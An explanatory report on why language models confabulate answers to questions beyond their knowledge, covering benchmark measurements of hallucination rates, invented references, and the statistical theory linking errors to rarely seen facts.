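# Why Language Models Give Plausible but Unreliable Answers Beyond Their Knowledge, and How This Can Be Reduced

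## What does it mean for a language model to answer beyond its knowledge?

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large collection of text to continue whatever text it receives. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek are language models that their makers have trained further to hold a conversation. They answer many factual questions correctly. But when a question goes beyond what a model has learned, the model often answers anyway, as fluently and specifically as when it is correct.

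In November 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for (*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, 2026). ChatGPT, running GPT-5, gave "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", which has no word beginning with B, and added that the fund trades on the New York Stock Exchange. DeepSeek gave "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers were wrong, and none included an admission of ignorance or a question about where the letters came from. A diagram in the paper gives the correct meaning, Production Guild of Great Britain.

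### How a model produces an answer

A model writes one token at a time, a token being a short piece of text, often a word or part of a word. The network takes in everything so far (the question, plus whatever the model has already written) and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program picks one, adds it to the end, and runs the network again on the longer text. If words stand in for tokens, the probability of a whole passage is a product:

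p(w₁w₂…wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁…wₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of the next word given all the words before it. The program doesn't have to pick the most likely word every time. A setting called the temperature controls how far it may stray from that word, and some straying makes the text more varied and human-sounding, as Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* explains. This straying also means the same question can get different answers on different runs.

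The program could produce "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" in roughly this way. After the words "PGGB stands for", many continuations have some small probability, and most of them start with P. Suppose the program picks "Polynomial". Technical words then become more likely, and "Gaussian" fits both the topic and the letter G. By the fourth word the phrase looks like a term from a statistics textbook, but the program never looks it up in a list of real acronyms.

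Text can be fluent without being true, and a language model learns fluency much more easily than facts. The rules of spelling and grammar recur on every page of the training text, while the meaning of an obscure acronym may appear in a few places or none. Fluency and truth still often go together. For example, the best way to predict the word after "the capital of France is" is to have stored the fact that it is Paris. When the model has not stored the relevant fact, predicting the next word still produces a well-formed sentence, and the reader cannot tell from its style that the fact is missing.

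The probabilities come from two stages of training. In *pretraining*, the model predicts the next token in passages of text, and the training program adjusts the network's weights (many billions of numbers) so that the actual next token gets a higher probability. Nobody marks the statements in those passages as true or false. The model gets only examples of fluent writing, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out, and this alone creates some statistical pressure towards false answers about rare facts. The model's *parametric knowledge* is what it can afterwards recall from its weights without looking anything up.

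*Post-training* turns the resulting model into an assistant. Developers show the model examples of good replies, people or other programs rate the replies it gives, and further training makes highly rated kinds of reply more likely. *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes* (Pantsar and Fabry, 2024) lists three things developers want from this stage: comprehensible language, factual accuracy, and no harmful output. Developers pursue accuracy through ratings and rewards, without changing the token-by-token procedure.

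### Four ways to lack a fact

Alkaptonuria is a rare inherited disease that makes urine turn dark when left standing. Variants in a gene called HGD cause it, and medical texts have recorded this many times. A model asked which gene causes a more obscure disease may lack the answer for any of four reasons.

- **The fact was never in the training text.** Perhaps the only article that reports the gene was not in the collection.
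- **The fact was there, but rarely.** A single case report mentions the gene once, which is too little to leave a dependable trace in the weights.
- **The fact has changed.** Training text stops at some date, the cutoff. Geneticists may have found the gene after it, or withdrawn an earlier claim.
- **Nobody knows.** Many rare diseases still have no identified cause. The right reply is then itself a piece of knowledge, namely that the cause is unknown.

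*AbstentionBench* (2025) collects questions that a model ought to decline. It has separate categories for questions whose answers have gone out of date and questions whose answers nobody knows. It also includes questions that rest on a false premise, questions of taste, and questions too vague to answer. Even a better-informed model would have to decline these last three kinds or ask for more detail, because the problem is in the question.

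It is hard to tell from the outside whether a model never stored a fact or stored it and cannot reach it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested for this difference using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They gave each model the original passage, cut off just before the fact, and had it either complete the sentence or answer a question about the fact. If more than half of the gradable responses to either task were correct, they counted the fact as *encoded*. The test for *known* was stricter. The model had to answer four questions without the passage, and get each one right most of the time. Two questions followed the direction of the source text (where did Oasis play their first gig?) and two reversed it (which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?).

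The strongest models tested, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, had encoded 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% of the facts when they had to answer immediately. Letting a model write out its reasoning first recovered 40–65% of the facts it had encoded but could not recall directly. These results suggest that much of what looks like missing knowledge is failed recall.

Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They asked five models with freely downloadable weights about 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia, in both Arabic and English. Each model answered each question eight times, and they labelled a fact unknown if fewer than a quarter of the valid answers were right. Depending on the model and the language, 67–93% of the facts were unknown. For 91–98% of those, none of the eight attempts gave the right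 answer, and they conclude that the knowledge is missing.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. The Arabic facts are probably much scarcer in training text, and the models were mostly smaller. More importantly, Aijaz and colleagues never supplied the surrounding passage, the cue that let Calderon and colleagues detect stored facts. Their test therefore cannot rule out that the models store some of the unknown facts but fail to recall them when asked an ordinary question. They partly concede this, but reply that the gap is real for any practical purpose, which seems right for the person asking. Here, a question is beyond a model's knowledge if the model cannot reliably produce the answer from its weights when asked in an ordinary way.

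### Gaps in knowledge and other sources of error

A false answer most clearly comes from a gap in the model's knowledge when the answer changes for no reason, though some false answers have other causes. The preprint *Why language models hallucinate*, an earlier version of the PGGB paper, describes asking an open model for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, the model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

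In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues found the same pattern in biology. They asked Llama 2, an open model from 2023, what the protein STARD10 does. In one answer it inhibited a pathway called mTOR, and in others it regulated the cell's skeleton, the exchange of DNA between chromosomes, or the metabolism of fats. The reference answer is that it transfers lipids, so the answer about fat metabolism was close.

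A model that repeats a popular misconception is a different case, because it has learned a false claim that appears many times in its training text. It will tend to give the same wrong answer on every run.

Errors of reasoning are different because the model may have every fact it needs. Kalai and colleagues give the example of counting letters. A model may report three Ls in "SPELL" because it receives text as tokens rather than letters, which makes the letters harder to count.

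A model can also misreport a document that the user has supplied. For example, its summary might name the gene HPD when the document names HGD. HPD is a real gene, for the enzyme one step earlier in the same chemical pathway, but the correct name was in the model's input. *Fostering effective hybrid human-LLM reasoning and decision making* uses a common distinction between *factuality* errors, which contradict facts about the world, and *faithfulness* errors, which depart from the instructions or the supplied text. An answer can depart from the text by contradicting it or by adding something that it neither supports nor refutes.

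Researchers disagree on what to call such answers. "Hallucination" is the standard word, but in psychiatry it means perceiving something that isn't there, and Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, object that a language model perceives nothing. They prefer "confabulation", the clinical word for a false memory that fills a gap without any intent to deceive. The essay in Scientific American argues for "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech that is indifferent to truth. On that view, a chatbot bullshits even when it happens to be right. Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, answers that models can bullshit but need not, given appropriate guardrails. Pantsar and Fabry reject all three words as misleading metaphors from the human mind, and ask what would be lost by dropping them. Their complaint is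 fair, but nearly all the measurements in the field are labelled "hallucination", and a new word would make them harder to find. This report therefore uses the existing words, without implying that models have minds. *Hallucination* means a plausible statement by a model that is false or unsupported. *Confabulation* means a hallucination that fills a gap in knowledge with a specific answer for which the model had no adequate basis.

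Readers who go to the original papers should know that "confabulation" has two narrower technical senses, which pull in opposite directions. Farquhar and colleagues reserve it for wrong answers that are arbitrary, in that they shift with irrelevant details such as the random numbers behind the choice of tokens. Asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, for instance, a model sometimes named the correct mutant protein, KRAS G12C, and sometimes KRAS G12D. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, reserve it for questions that a model gets wrong under every rephrasing and every setting they try, without once expressing doubt. Since the sotorasib question sometimes gets the right answer, they would call its wrong answers a "semantic illusion". (One researcher, Yarin Gal of Oxford, signed both papers.)

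The broader definition covers both a model that guesses differently each time and one that makes the same baseless guess each time. Its drawback is that a single answer doesn't show whether the model had a basis for it. Researchers have to infer this by repeating the question, rephrasing it, or examining the network's internal state.

### Terms for the remedies

A model *abstains* when it declines to answer a question because it does not know the answer. For example, it might say "I don't know" when asked which gene causes alkaptonuria. Every reply to a question with a single right answer is a correct answer, an error, or an abstention.

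*Calibration* is agreement between how confident a model is and how often it is right. Kalai and colleagues borrow an older comparison with weather forecasting, in which it should rain on about 70% of the days that a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain. If a model has 70% confidence in each of a hundred answers about disease genes, about seventy should be correct. A model can be perfectly calibrated without being accurate, for example if it is always wrong and always gives its answers zero confidence.

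*Grounding* means tying an answer to an outside source that supports it. The most common way to attempt this is *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), in which a program searches a collection of documents and adds what it finds to the model's input before the model answers. For the alkaptonuria question, the search might find a paragraph in a medical review that names HGD, and the model would answer with that paragraph in its input.

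Other sources store facts in a more regular form than prose. A *knowledge graph* stores them as triples of subject, relation and object, such as (HGD, causes, alkaptonuria), which a program can look up or join to other triples. An *ontology* formally defines the kinds of things in a domain, the relations allowed between them, and the rules they obey. It might state that alkaptonuria is a metabolic disease and that only a gene can be the subject of a triple like this one. An answer that gave the subject as homogentisic acid, the substance that builds up in patients, would break that rule because the acid is a chemical.

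A *curated database* is a collection of records that experts or an official body maintain and correct. One example is Online Mendelian Inheritance in Man, a catalogue of human genes and genetic disorders. Its entry for alkaptonuria names the gene that causes the disorder and cites the publications that support this claim. A database's *coverage* is the share of the questions or claims at hand about which it has any information. Every major catalogue of genetic disease includes alkaptonuria, but a disorder that doctors first described last month may not be in any of them.

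## How often does it happen, and how is it measured?

How often a language model hallucinates depends on the questions and on whether it can search the web. A model that gets every capital city right may get most questions about minor court cases wrong, but do far better on them with web search. To compare models, researchers give them all the same questions, often with search tools switched off. A test without search, called a *closed-book* test, measures the knowledge stored in a model's parameters and whether the model declines to answer when it lacks that knowledge.

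### Scoring a closed-book test

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a closed-book test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields including business, law, health, software and the sciences. The researchers work at Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and has kept running this test on new ones.

A program built on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from official documentation and other authoritative publications. It was meant to write questions that only an expert could answer, and it rewrote or discarded ambiguous ones. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" could have many answers, so the program changed it to a question about a Privy Council case decided in 2020. It dropped a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation was last changed, because the answer contains no information about the programming language.

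The model under test gets no documents or tools. It is instructed to give only the answer, and to be clear if it does not know, because admitting this is better than giving a wrong answer. A second model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, compares each reply with the reference answer and gives it one of four grades. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, to one decimal place, and the reference answer is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. A reply of "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and "I'm not certain" counts as not attempted.

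Let c, p, i and a be the percentages of all questions that receive these four grades, in that order. Jackson and colleagues calculate three numbers from them:

- accuracy = c
- hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)
- index = c − i

The index runs from −100 to 100. It is zero for a model that gives as many wrong answers as right ones.

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model fails to answer correctly, not among all questions. In spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had an accuracy of 57% and a hallucination rate of 86% on this test. For every 100 questions, it gave 57 correct answers and about 37 wrong ones, and those 37 are 86% of the 43 questions it did not answer correctly. The other six or so replies were partial answers or abstentions. Its index was therefore about 57 − 37 = 20.

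Because the denominator leaves out correct answers, the hallucination rate can also rise when a model improves. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, gets 25 wrong and declines 25. Its hallucination rate is 25 out of 50, or 50%. If further training teaches it the answers to 15 of the questions it declined, it still gives the same 25 wrong answers, but the denominator falls to 35 and the rate rises to 71%.

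A model can also score well while knowing little. In the first round of results, in November 2025, Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5 answered only 16% of the questions correctly, against 39% for GPT-5 at its "high" reasoning setting (which lets a model write out more reasoning before it answers). But Haiku's hallucination rate was 26% and GPT-5's was 81%. This gave Haiku an index of about −6 and GPT-5 about −10, so Haiku scored higher with less than half as many correct answers. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that declined every question would score 0, which would have put it fourth among the 36 models they tested. The model that declined most often still attempted 42% of the questions. A low hallucination rate is therefore weak evidence that a model is useful unless its accuracy is also reported. In September 2026, for example, the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis'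 *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard was 1%, achieved by MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

### Closed-book results from 2025 to late 2026

Only three of the 36 models had an index above zero in November 2025. The best, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 4.8. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with 44, and Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 67%.

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that it had published or that had become too easy to separate the models, added new ones, and revised those that were ambiguous or had errors. Most models score lower on the new set, version 1.1, but newer models have already beaten the highest scores on the old one. Claude Fable 5.2 has both the highest index score (67) and the highest accuracy (79%) on the *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard.

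The table compares some of these models. A tilde marks a figure calculated from the others, and the words in brackets are reasoning settings.

| Question set and date | Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers, out of all questions | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 36% | ~49% | ~31% | 5 |
| Original, November 2025 | GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | ~49% | ~−10 |
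| Original, spring 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 57% | 86% | ~37% | ~20 |
| Original, September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (max) | 63% | 51% | ~19% | 43 |
| Original, September 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 50% | 15% | ~8% | 42 |
| Version 1.1, late 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 11% | ~5% | 54 |
| Version 1.1, late 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | ~57% | ~12% | 67 |

Reports in November 2026 gave the hallucination rate of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon as either 4.2% or 11.4%. The two figures match different reasoning settings. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives 11% with high reasoning, and the leaderboard gives 4% with medium reasoning. More reasoning apparently made the model more likely to answer, including when it was wrong.

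Developers have reduced false answers by giving models more knowledge and by getting them to decline more often. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) shows that two models can reach the same index score in different ways. Per 100 questions, GPT-6 Astra gave about 13 more correct answers than Gemini 4 Argon, but also about 11 more wrong ones. Argon was slightly less accurate than Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model with 55% accuracy. Its advantage was that it declined far more often when it did not have the right answer.

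Astra and Argon score almost the same on the index because one wrong answer cancels one right answer. Someone checking drug doses would weigh right and wrong answers differently. The choice of weights matters less for the two newest models in the table, Fable 5.2 and Carbon. Fable 5.2 gives about 21 more correct answers per hundred questions than Carbon, and about seven more wrong ones. A wrong answer would have to do nearly three times as much harm as a correct answer does good for Carbon to be the better choice. Even so, Fable 5.2 gives a false answer to more than half of the questions it cannot answer correctly.

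Jackson and colleagues found that among models with downloadable weights, larger ones were clearly more accurate but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates. The best model in that first round varied by subject. Claude Opus 4.1 led in law, software and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and the sciences.

### What changes when models can search

Scores on SimpleQA, an older test, depend heavily on whether the model can search the web. OpenAI released the test in October 2024, with 4,326 short questions that each have one undisputed answer. People wrote the questions and selected ones that OpenAI's models of the time sometimes got wrong. GPT-4o, then a leading model, answered 38% correctly without web search. In March 2025, OpenAI reported 90% for a version of GPT-4o that could search.

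When models score 90% on a test, there is little room left to tell which is better. The test also no longer measures what a model knows, since the model can find and copy most of the answers from web pages. Some of the remaining "errors" are faults in the questions. In 2025, Google researchers published SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned set of 1,000 questions, after removing duplicates and incorrect reference answers.

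SimpleQA had already separated wrong answers from abstentions and suggested subtracting points for wrong ones. The AA-Omniscience index does this, and subtracts one point for each wrong answer.

### Answers that change from day to day

Most benchmarks put each question to a model only once, so they cannot detect answers that vary from one run to the next.

Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes a 2026 test in which staff at the British fact-checking charity put 22 questions to several leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. The staff scored the answers by hand, checking whether the claims were accurate and up to date, whether the chatbot communicated uncertainty and named good sources, whether its answers stayed materially the same over time, and whether it treated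 democratic questions in a balanced way.

Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the central piece of misinformation behind the more sensitive questions. But some presented outdated figures or policies as current, and several presented a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied in all four nations. In a few cases the answers were clearly inconsistent, and one model failed to give a coherent answer.

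These 22 questions are too few to give a general error rate, and not every failure was a confabulation. A chatbot that gives last year's benefit rate, for example, has a basis for its answer, but an outdated one. Repeating the questions is still useful, because large benchmarks can hide this kind of instability. When Jackson and colleagues ran their test ten times on a sample of models, the index hardly changed, which is a good reason to trust a ranking from a single run. But the index can stay nearly the same while individual answers change, if about as many go from right to wrong as from wrong to right.

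### Invented references

References are unusually easy to check because a reader can look up whether the cited work exists. In 2023, Walters and Wilder searched for the works cited in short literature reviews written by ChatGPT, using GPT-3.5, and found that 55% of the citations were fake.

In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) repeated the test on newer models with the original prompts. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol rarely invented a reference, though some other models still invented them. In a commentary on the study, also titled *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, Turner (2026) describes the leading models' rate of invented references as at or approaching zero.

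The citation finding was one of 50 well-known findings that Queen and Zou, both at Stanford, tried to reproduce on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend line to the size of the effect against the models' release dates. They called a finding "expired" if the line had fallen to a fifth of the original effect or less by the end of September 2026. Twenty-two findings had expired, including the one about citations. Another 17 had weakened, eight had persisted and three had grown stronger.

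A finding is judged expired based on the trend, so it can still hold for particular models. Findings that had only weakened include hallucinations in niche domains and invented names of software packages. The newest models have therefore nearly stopped one conspicuous kind of confabulation, but they still have the gaps in knowledge that cause other kinds.

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four large repositories. The number of references to works that do not exist rose sharply after language models came into wide use, reaching a conservative estimate of 146,932 in 2025 alone. These fake references were especially common in fields that had adopted AI quickly and in papers whose wording suggested AI assistance. Preprint moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them.

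The two results are compatible. Researchers wrote the 2025 papers with models from 2025 or earlier, and not always the best ones. The number of fake references also depends on how many people use a model and how many check its output, so it can rise while the rate per answer falls. Yin's count is the better guide to the damage up to 2025, while Queen and Zou's test is more informative about what a new model does today.

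Both studies count works that cannot be found. A *reference failure* is citing a source that does not exist, or misdescribing one. In a *content failure*, the source is real but does not support the claim. Readers can notice a content failure only by reading the source, so a model that stopped inventing references could still mislead them about what the literature contains.

### What the measures miss

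The questions in AA-Omniscience and SimpleQA have short answers, such as a name, a date or a number. People often ask for an explanation, a summary or a legal memo, which may contain dozens of claims, so a score on short answers doesn't directly show how often long ones contain errors. If each claim has a 5% chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent, a passage of 20 claims has a 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, chance of containing at least one error. Errors in real text tend to cluster, so the true figure would differ.

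Grading long answers takes more work because the grader has to pick out each claim and check it. A few benchmarks attempt this, including HalluHard, which tests models in multi-turn conversations. Artificial Analysis also runs a test of 120 legal tasks and checks every finished document against the case files. A document that contains a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets all the other criteria.

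The rates also depend heavily on who chose the questions and how. Jackson and colleagues tested the AA-Omniscience questions on leading models to make sure they were hard enough, so the rates are bound to be higher than in everyday use. All the questions are in English, many of the sources are American or British, and GPT-5 wrote the questions, which might favour models of the same family. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge all of this. Each question also has a known answer, so the test leaves out the unanswerable questions and false premises that *AbstentionBench* collects. Models in the test are told that "I don't know" is welcome, which chatbot users seldom say, so a model may decline more readily in the test than elsewhere. How readily it declines also depends on how its developer graded it in training.

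Changing the questions in a test can change a model's measured hallucination rate. Gemini 4 Argon had a hallucination rate of 15% on the original set and 4% on version 1.1, with almost the same accuracy (50% and 48%). GPT-6 Astra's rate barely changed, from 51% to 50%. This may be because version 1.1 corrected faulty questions. If a reference answer is wrong, the test counts a correct answer as a hallucination. A few such questions would make up only a small share of Astra's many wrong answers, but could account for much of Argon's smaller total.

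Automatic graders also introduce errors. Jackson and colleagues chose Gemini 2.5 Flash because it agreed with human graders better than three alternatives did, but their published instructions to it are not fully consistent. The grader should accept 100.2 million as correct if the reference answer is 100 million, but if the reference answer is 28 million, it should mark 28.1 million as only partially correct for giving too much detail. The version number "1.5" is incorrect when the reference is "1.5.0", so it counts toward the hallucination rate just as an answer with no basis at all does. Such cases mattered little when models got a third or a half of the questions wrong, but for a model that gets 2% wrong, as Argon does on the new set, a grading error on one question in a hundred could halve the measured hallucination rate or raise it by half.

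## Why does learning from text lead to false answers about rare facts?

Models guess partly because of pretraining, when they learn to imitate text. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model that imitates its training text well will produce some false statements even if everything in that text is true. Their proof relates writing an answer to the simpler task of judging whether a given answer is valid.

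### From writing an answer to judging one

When someone asks a language model for a particular person's birthday, there are 366 plausible replies, ignoring leap years: the 365 dates and "I don't know". The set V contains the two valid replies, the correct date and "I don't know". The set E contains the 364 wrong dates. The training text contains only valid replies. The model gives each reply a probability, and its error rate, err, is the total probability it gives to the replies in E.

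The judging task is called "Is-It-Valid", or IIV. Half of its examples come from the training text and are labeled "valid". The other half are wrong replies, picked at random from E and labeled "error". A language model can do this task without further training. Its verdict is "valid" if it gives the reply a probability above 1/|E| (here 1/364), and "error" otherwise. The share of wrong verdicts is err_iiv, which would be 0.5 for random guessing.

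The theorem states that for any language model,

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- **err** is the probability that the model produces a false reply.
- **err_iiv** is the model's error rate as a judge of validity.
- **|V|** and **|E|** are the numbers of valid and wrong replies. If there are many questions, the bound uses the largest |V| and the smallest |E| among them.
- **δ** measures miscalibration. Take all the replies to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|. δ is the difference between how often the model produces one of these replies and how often one appears in the training text.

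Suppose the model misjudges 10% of the examples and δ is 0.02. Then err is at least 2 × 0.10 − 2/364 − 0.02, or about 17%.

The factor of 2 arises in both ways of misjudging a reply. If the model accepts a wrong date, it produces that date with a probability of more than 1/364, which is at least twice the date's 1/728 share of the IIV examples. If the model rejects a correct date, it must give that date very little probability. But a calibrated model produces low-probability replies about as often as they appear in the training text, so nearly all of the missing probability must go to wrong dates. Valid examples make up only half of the IIV test, which gives the factor of 2 in this case.

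Two extreme models show what the theorem allows. Suppose the training text always answers birthday questions with a date but never mentions this person.

- **A model that guesses evenly** gives each date a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold, so the model rejects every date, including the correct one, and err_iiv is 0.5. No reply is above the threshold, so δ is 0. The bound is then 99.5%, and the true error rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.
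- **A model that always replies "I don't know"** never produces an error. Its err_iiv is also 0.5, but δ is 1, because it always gives a reply that never appears in the training text. The bound falls below zero and rules nothing out.

The theorem therefore allows for a model that never errs, but such a model can match the frequencies of its training text only if it can distinguish valid replies from wrong ones.

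### Why the bound concerns pretrained models

Pretraining rewards a model for matching those frequencies. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual text. Kalai and colleagues consider multiplying the probabilities of all replies above the threshold by one factor and adjusting the rest so that the total is still 1. They show that δ is the slope of the penalty as this factor changes. If δ is not zero, some small change to the factor would reduce the penalty, so training should leave δ small.

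OpenAI's preprint of the paper reproduces measurements on GPT-4 that fit this account. On multiple-choice questions, the pretrained model's probabilities closely matched how often it was right. They matched less well after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training. Post-training can therefore remove the kind of calibration that the bound depends on. A model that declines whenever it is unsure can't have this kind of calibration, though its stated confidence could still be calibrated in the ordinary sense. However, common ways of grading models discourage developers from training them to decline.

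The theorem also assumes, unrealistically, that the training text has no errors and that users ask questions similar to those in it. Kalai and colleagues expect the model to make more errors when these assumptions fail, which seems likely because real text contains mistakes that the model can copy.

The bound is larger when valid replies are harder to recognise. Spelling follows patterns, so a good model easily rejects "Greatings". Other errors occur when a model is badly suited to a pattern that exists. Trigram models, common in the 1980s and 1990s, predicted each word from only the previous two. After "completely out of", such a model cannot use whether the sentence began with "She lost it" or "He lost it", so if both are equally common, it gets "her mind" or "his mind" wrong at least half the time. Birthdays follow no pattern that a larger or better-designed network could learn, so a model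 cannot work out a date that was missing from its training data.

### Facts that appear only once

For facts without a pattern, the size of the bound depends on how many facts the training text leaves out. Alan Turing found a way to estimate how much is missing from a collection, which his colleague I. J. Good published in 1953. Suppose a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and 20 of them are the only one of their species on the list. The *Good–Turing estimate* is that the next bird has a 20% chance of belonging to a new species. The reason is that if we removed one of the 100 records at random, there would be a 20% chance that its species did not appear among the other 99.

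The same reasoning applies to birthdays. If 20% of the birthday statements in the training text concern people whose birthdays appear there only once, there is about a 20% chance that the next birthday question concerns someone whose birthday doesn't appear there at all. Kalai and colleagues note in their proof that the training text contains no information about these missing birthdays, so the model would be the same if someone chose them after training ended. On average, any model does no better than a coin toss at judging whether an answer about them is correct.

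Call the share of statements that appear exactly once the *singleton rate*, sr, and the total number of training examples N. With a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The third term allows for chance in which facts appear in the text. With a singleton rate of 20% and a billion examples, it is only 0.005, so a perfectly calibrated model would err at least 19% of the time. With ten million examples, this minimum is about 15%. With a few thousand, the third term is greater than 1, so the bound is useless. For large collections, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, we can expect a pretrained model to err on at least about 20% of birthday questions.

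The singletons indicate how much is missing from the training data, and a model can still get the singletons themselves right. Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated learner that memorises every answer it has seen, singletons included, and guesses evenly on the rest. Its error rate is at most about sr, so the bound is nearly the best possible. Real models also make errors on some facts they have seen once, because they forget or fail to recall them.

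National capitals, by contrast, each appear many times in the training text, so their singleton rate is close to zero and the bound gives no reason to expect errors. In practice, models rarely get them wrong.

The rate also depends on what one counts. *LMEnt* (2025) describes a training collection of 3.6 billion tokens in which links identify people, places and other entities. About 4.3 million entities have at least one link, but only 13,000 have more than 1,000. The 993,000 entities with exactly one link make up 23% of the linked entities but account for less than 1% of the 115 million links. Both percentages are based on links rather than facts, so neither is a true singleton rate. Still, they suggest why a model can do well on the questions people ask most often and badly on a test that gives every entity equal weight.

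Invented references do not fit this account well. Authors, journals and libraries all list published works, so few references should appear only once in the training data, yet models have often invented them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause is the network itself, which stores titles less reliably than a database would. That may also help explain why newer models have nearly stopped inventing references but still guess at other facts.

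Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested an earlier version of the bound on models small enough to control every fact. They used 10,000 film records, each listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year, to train simple models that predicted each item from the one before it. As the share of facts that appeared only once (the singleton rate) rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. Hallucination rose only half as much as the singleton rate, but miscalibration also increased, and the bound subtracts miscalibration from the singleton rate.

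They then tried to reduce hallucination by deliberately making models miscalibrated. They trained small neural networks on invented biographies and repeated some of the biographies many times. In one network, T5-Small, repeating 5% of the biographies ten times late in training cut hallucination by about 40%, but accuracy stopped improving, whereas it continued to rise slowly with ordinary training. In two versions of GPT-2, whose design is closer to that of today's chatbots, early repetition cut hallucination by only 8–10%, and late repetition made them worse. The experiment is stronger evidence for the theory than for the remedy, which may also lead a model to bring up the repeated facts too often.

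### How accuracy depends on training frequency

Before this theory appeared, researchers had already found that models struggle with rare facts. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), Kandpal, Deng and colleagues counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of a question and its answer. Models answered correctly more often when there were more such documents. They found both correlational and causal evidence for this, in models with up to 176 billion parameters (weights). They estimated that models would have to be many orders of magnitude larger to do well on questions with little support in the training text.

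Newer work also supports the link with frequency. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) examines models whose training text is public and distinguishes how often an entity appears under any name from how often it appears under the particular name used in the question. In every model, higher frequency of either kind goes with higher accuracy. A model may therefore answer wrongly when a question uses an unusual name for a well-known person, even if it would answer correctly with the usual name. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia's survey, *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), lists specialised, cultural and time-bound facts, as well as obscure names, among the rare knowledge that models often lack.

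The estimate about size now looks too pessimistic, at least for facts that are in the training text. Calderon and colleagues' study of stored but unrecalled facts found that the best models of early 2026 had stored rare facts nearly as often as popular ones, but recalled them much less often. The storage gap was much larger in Gemma 3 4B, a small model. These results suggest that larger models mainly gained the ability to store rare facts, and that a fact's frequency still affects whether they can recall it.

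*Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tests 32 models on little-known facts for which sources give more than one account. The three strongest models recalled at least one verified answer for all but 2.2–2.7% of the facts. This does not mean that they know nearly all rare facts, because giving any one of several accepted answers is easier than giving the only correct one. Open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters recalled every documented account for only 5% of the facts on average, and the best model with more than a trillion parameters did so for 52%.

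Both studies use documented facts, and Calderon and colleagues took theirs from Wikipedia, a standard part of training text. The singleton bound concerns facts that are missing from the training text, such as a date in a local newspaper that no one has put online, so better recall would not help with them.

### When a common association overrides the question

Common associations in text can also cause errors even when a model knows every fact it needs. When asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, many models recommend walking, even though the car has to be there. This is presumably because text usually pairs short distances with walking. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong et al., 2026) uses this example to argue that a common association can outweigh the evidence in a prompt.

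In one mathematical model, a prompt activates two competing associations, a correct one and a misleading shortcut. The odds of the wrong answer depend on how much more often the shortcut appeared in training, multiplied by how strongly it leads to its answer compared with the correct association. The simplest version of the theorem assumes that the language model gives no weight to evidence in the rest of the prompt, but does not prove that language models do this. A more general version lets the evidence affect the answer, up to a limit.

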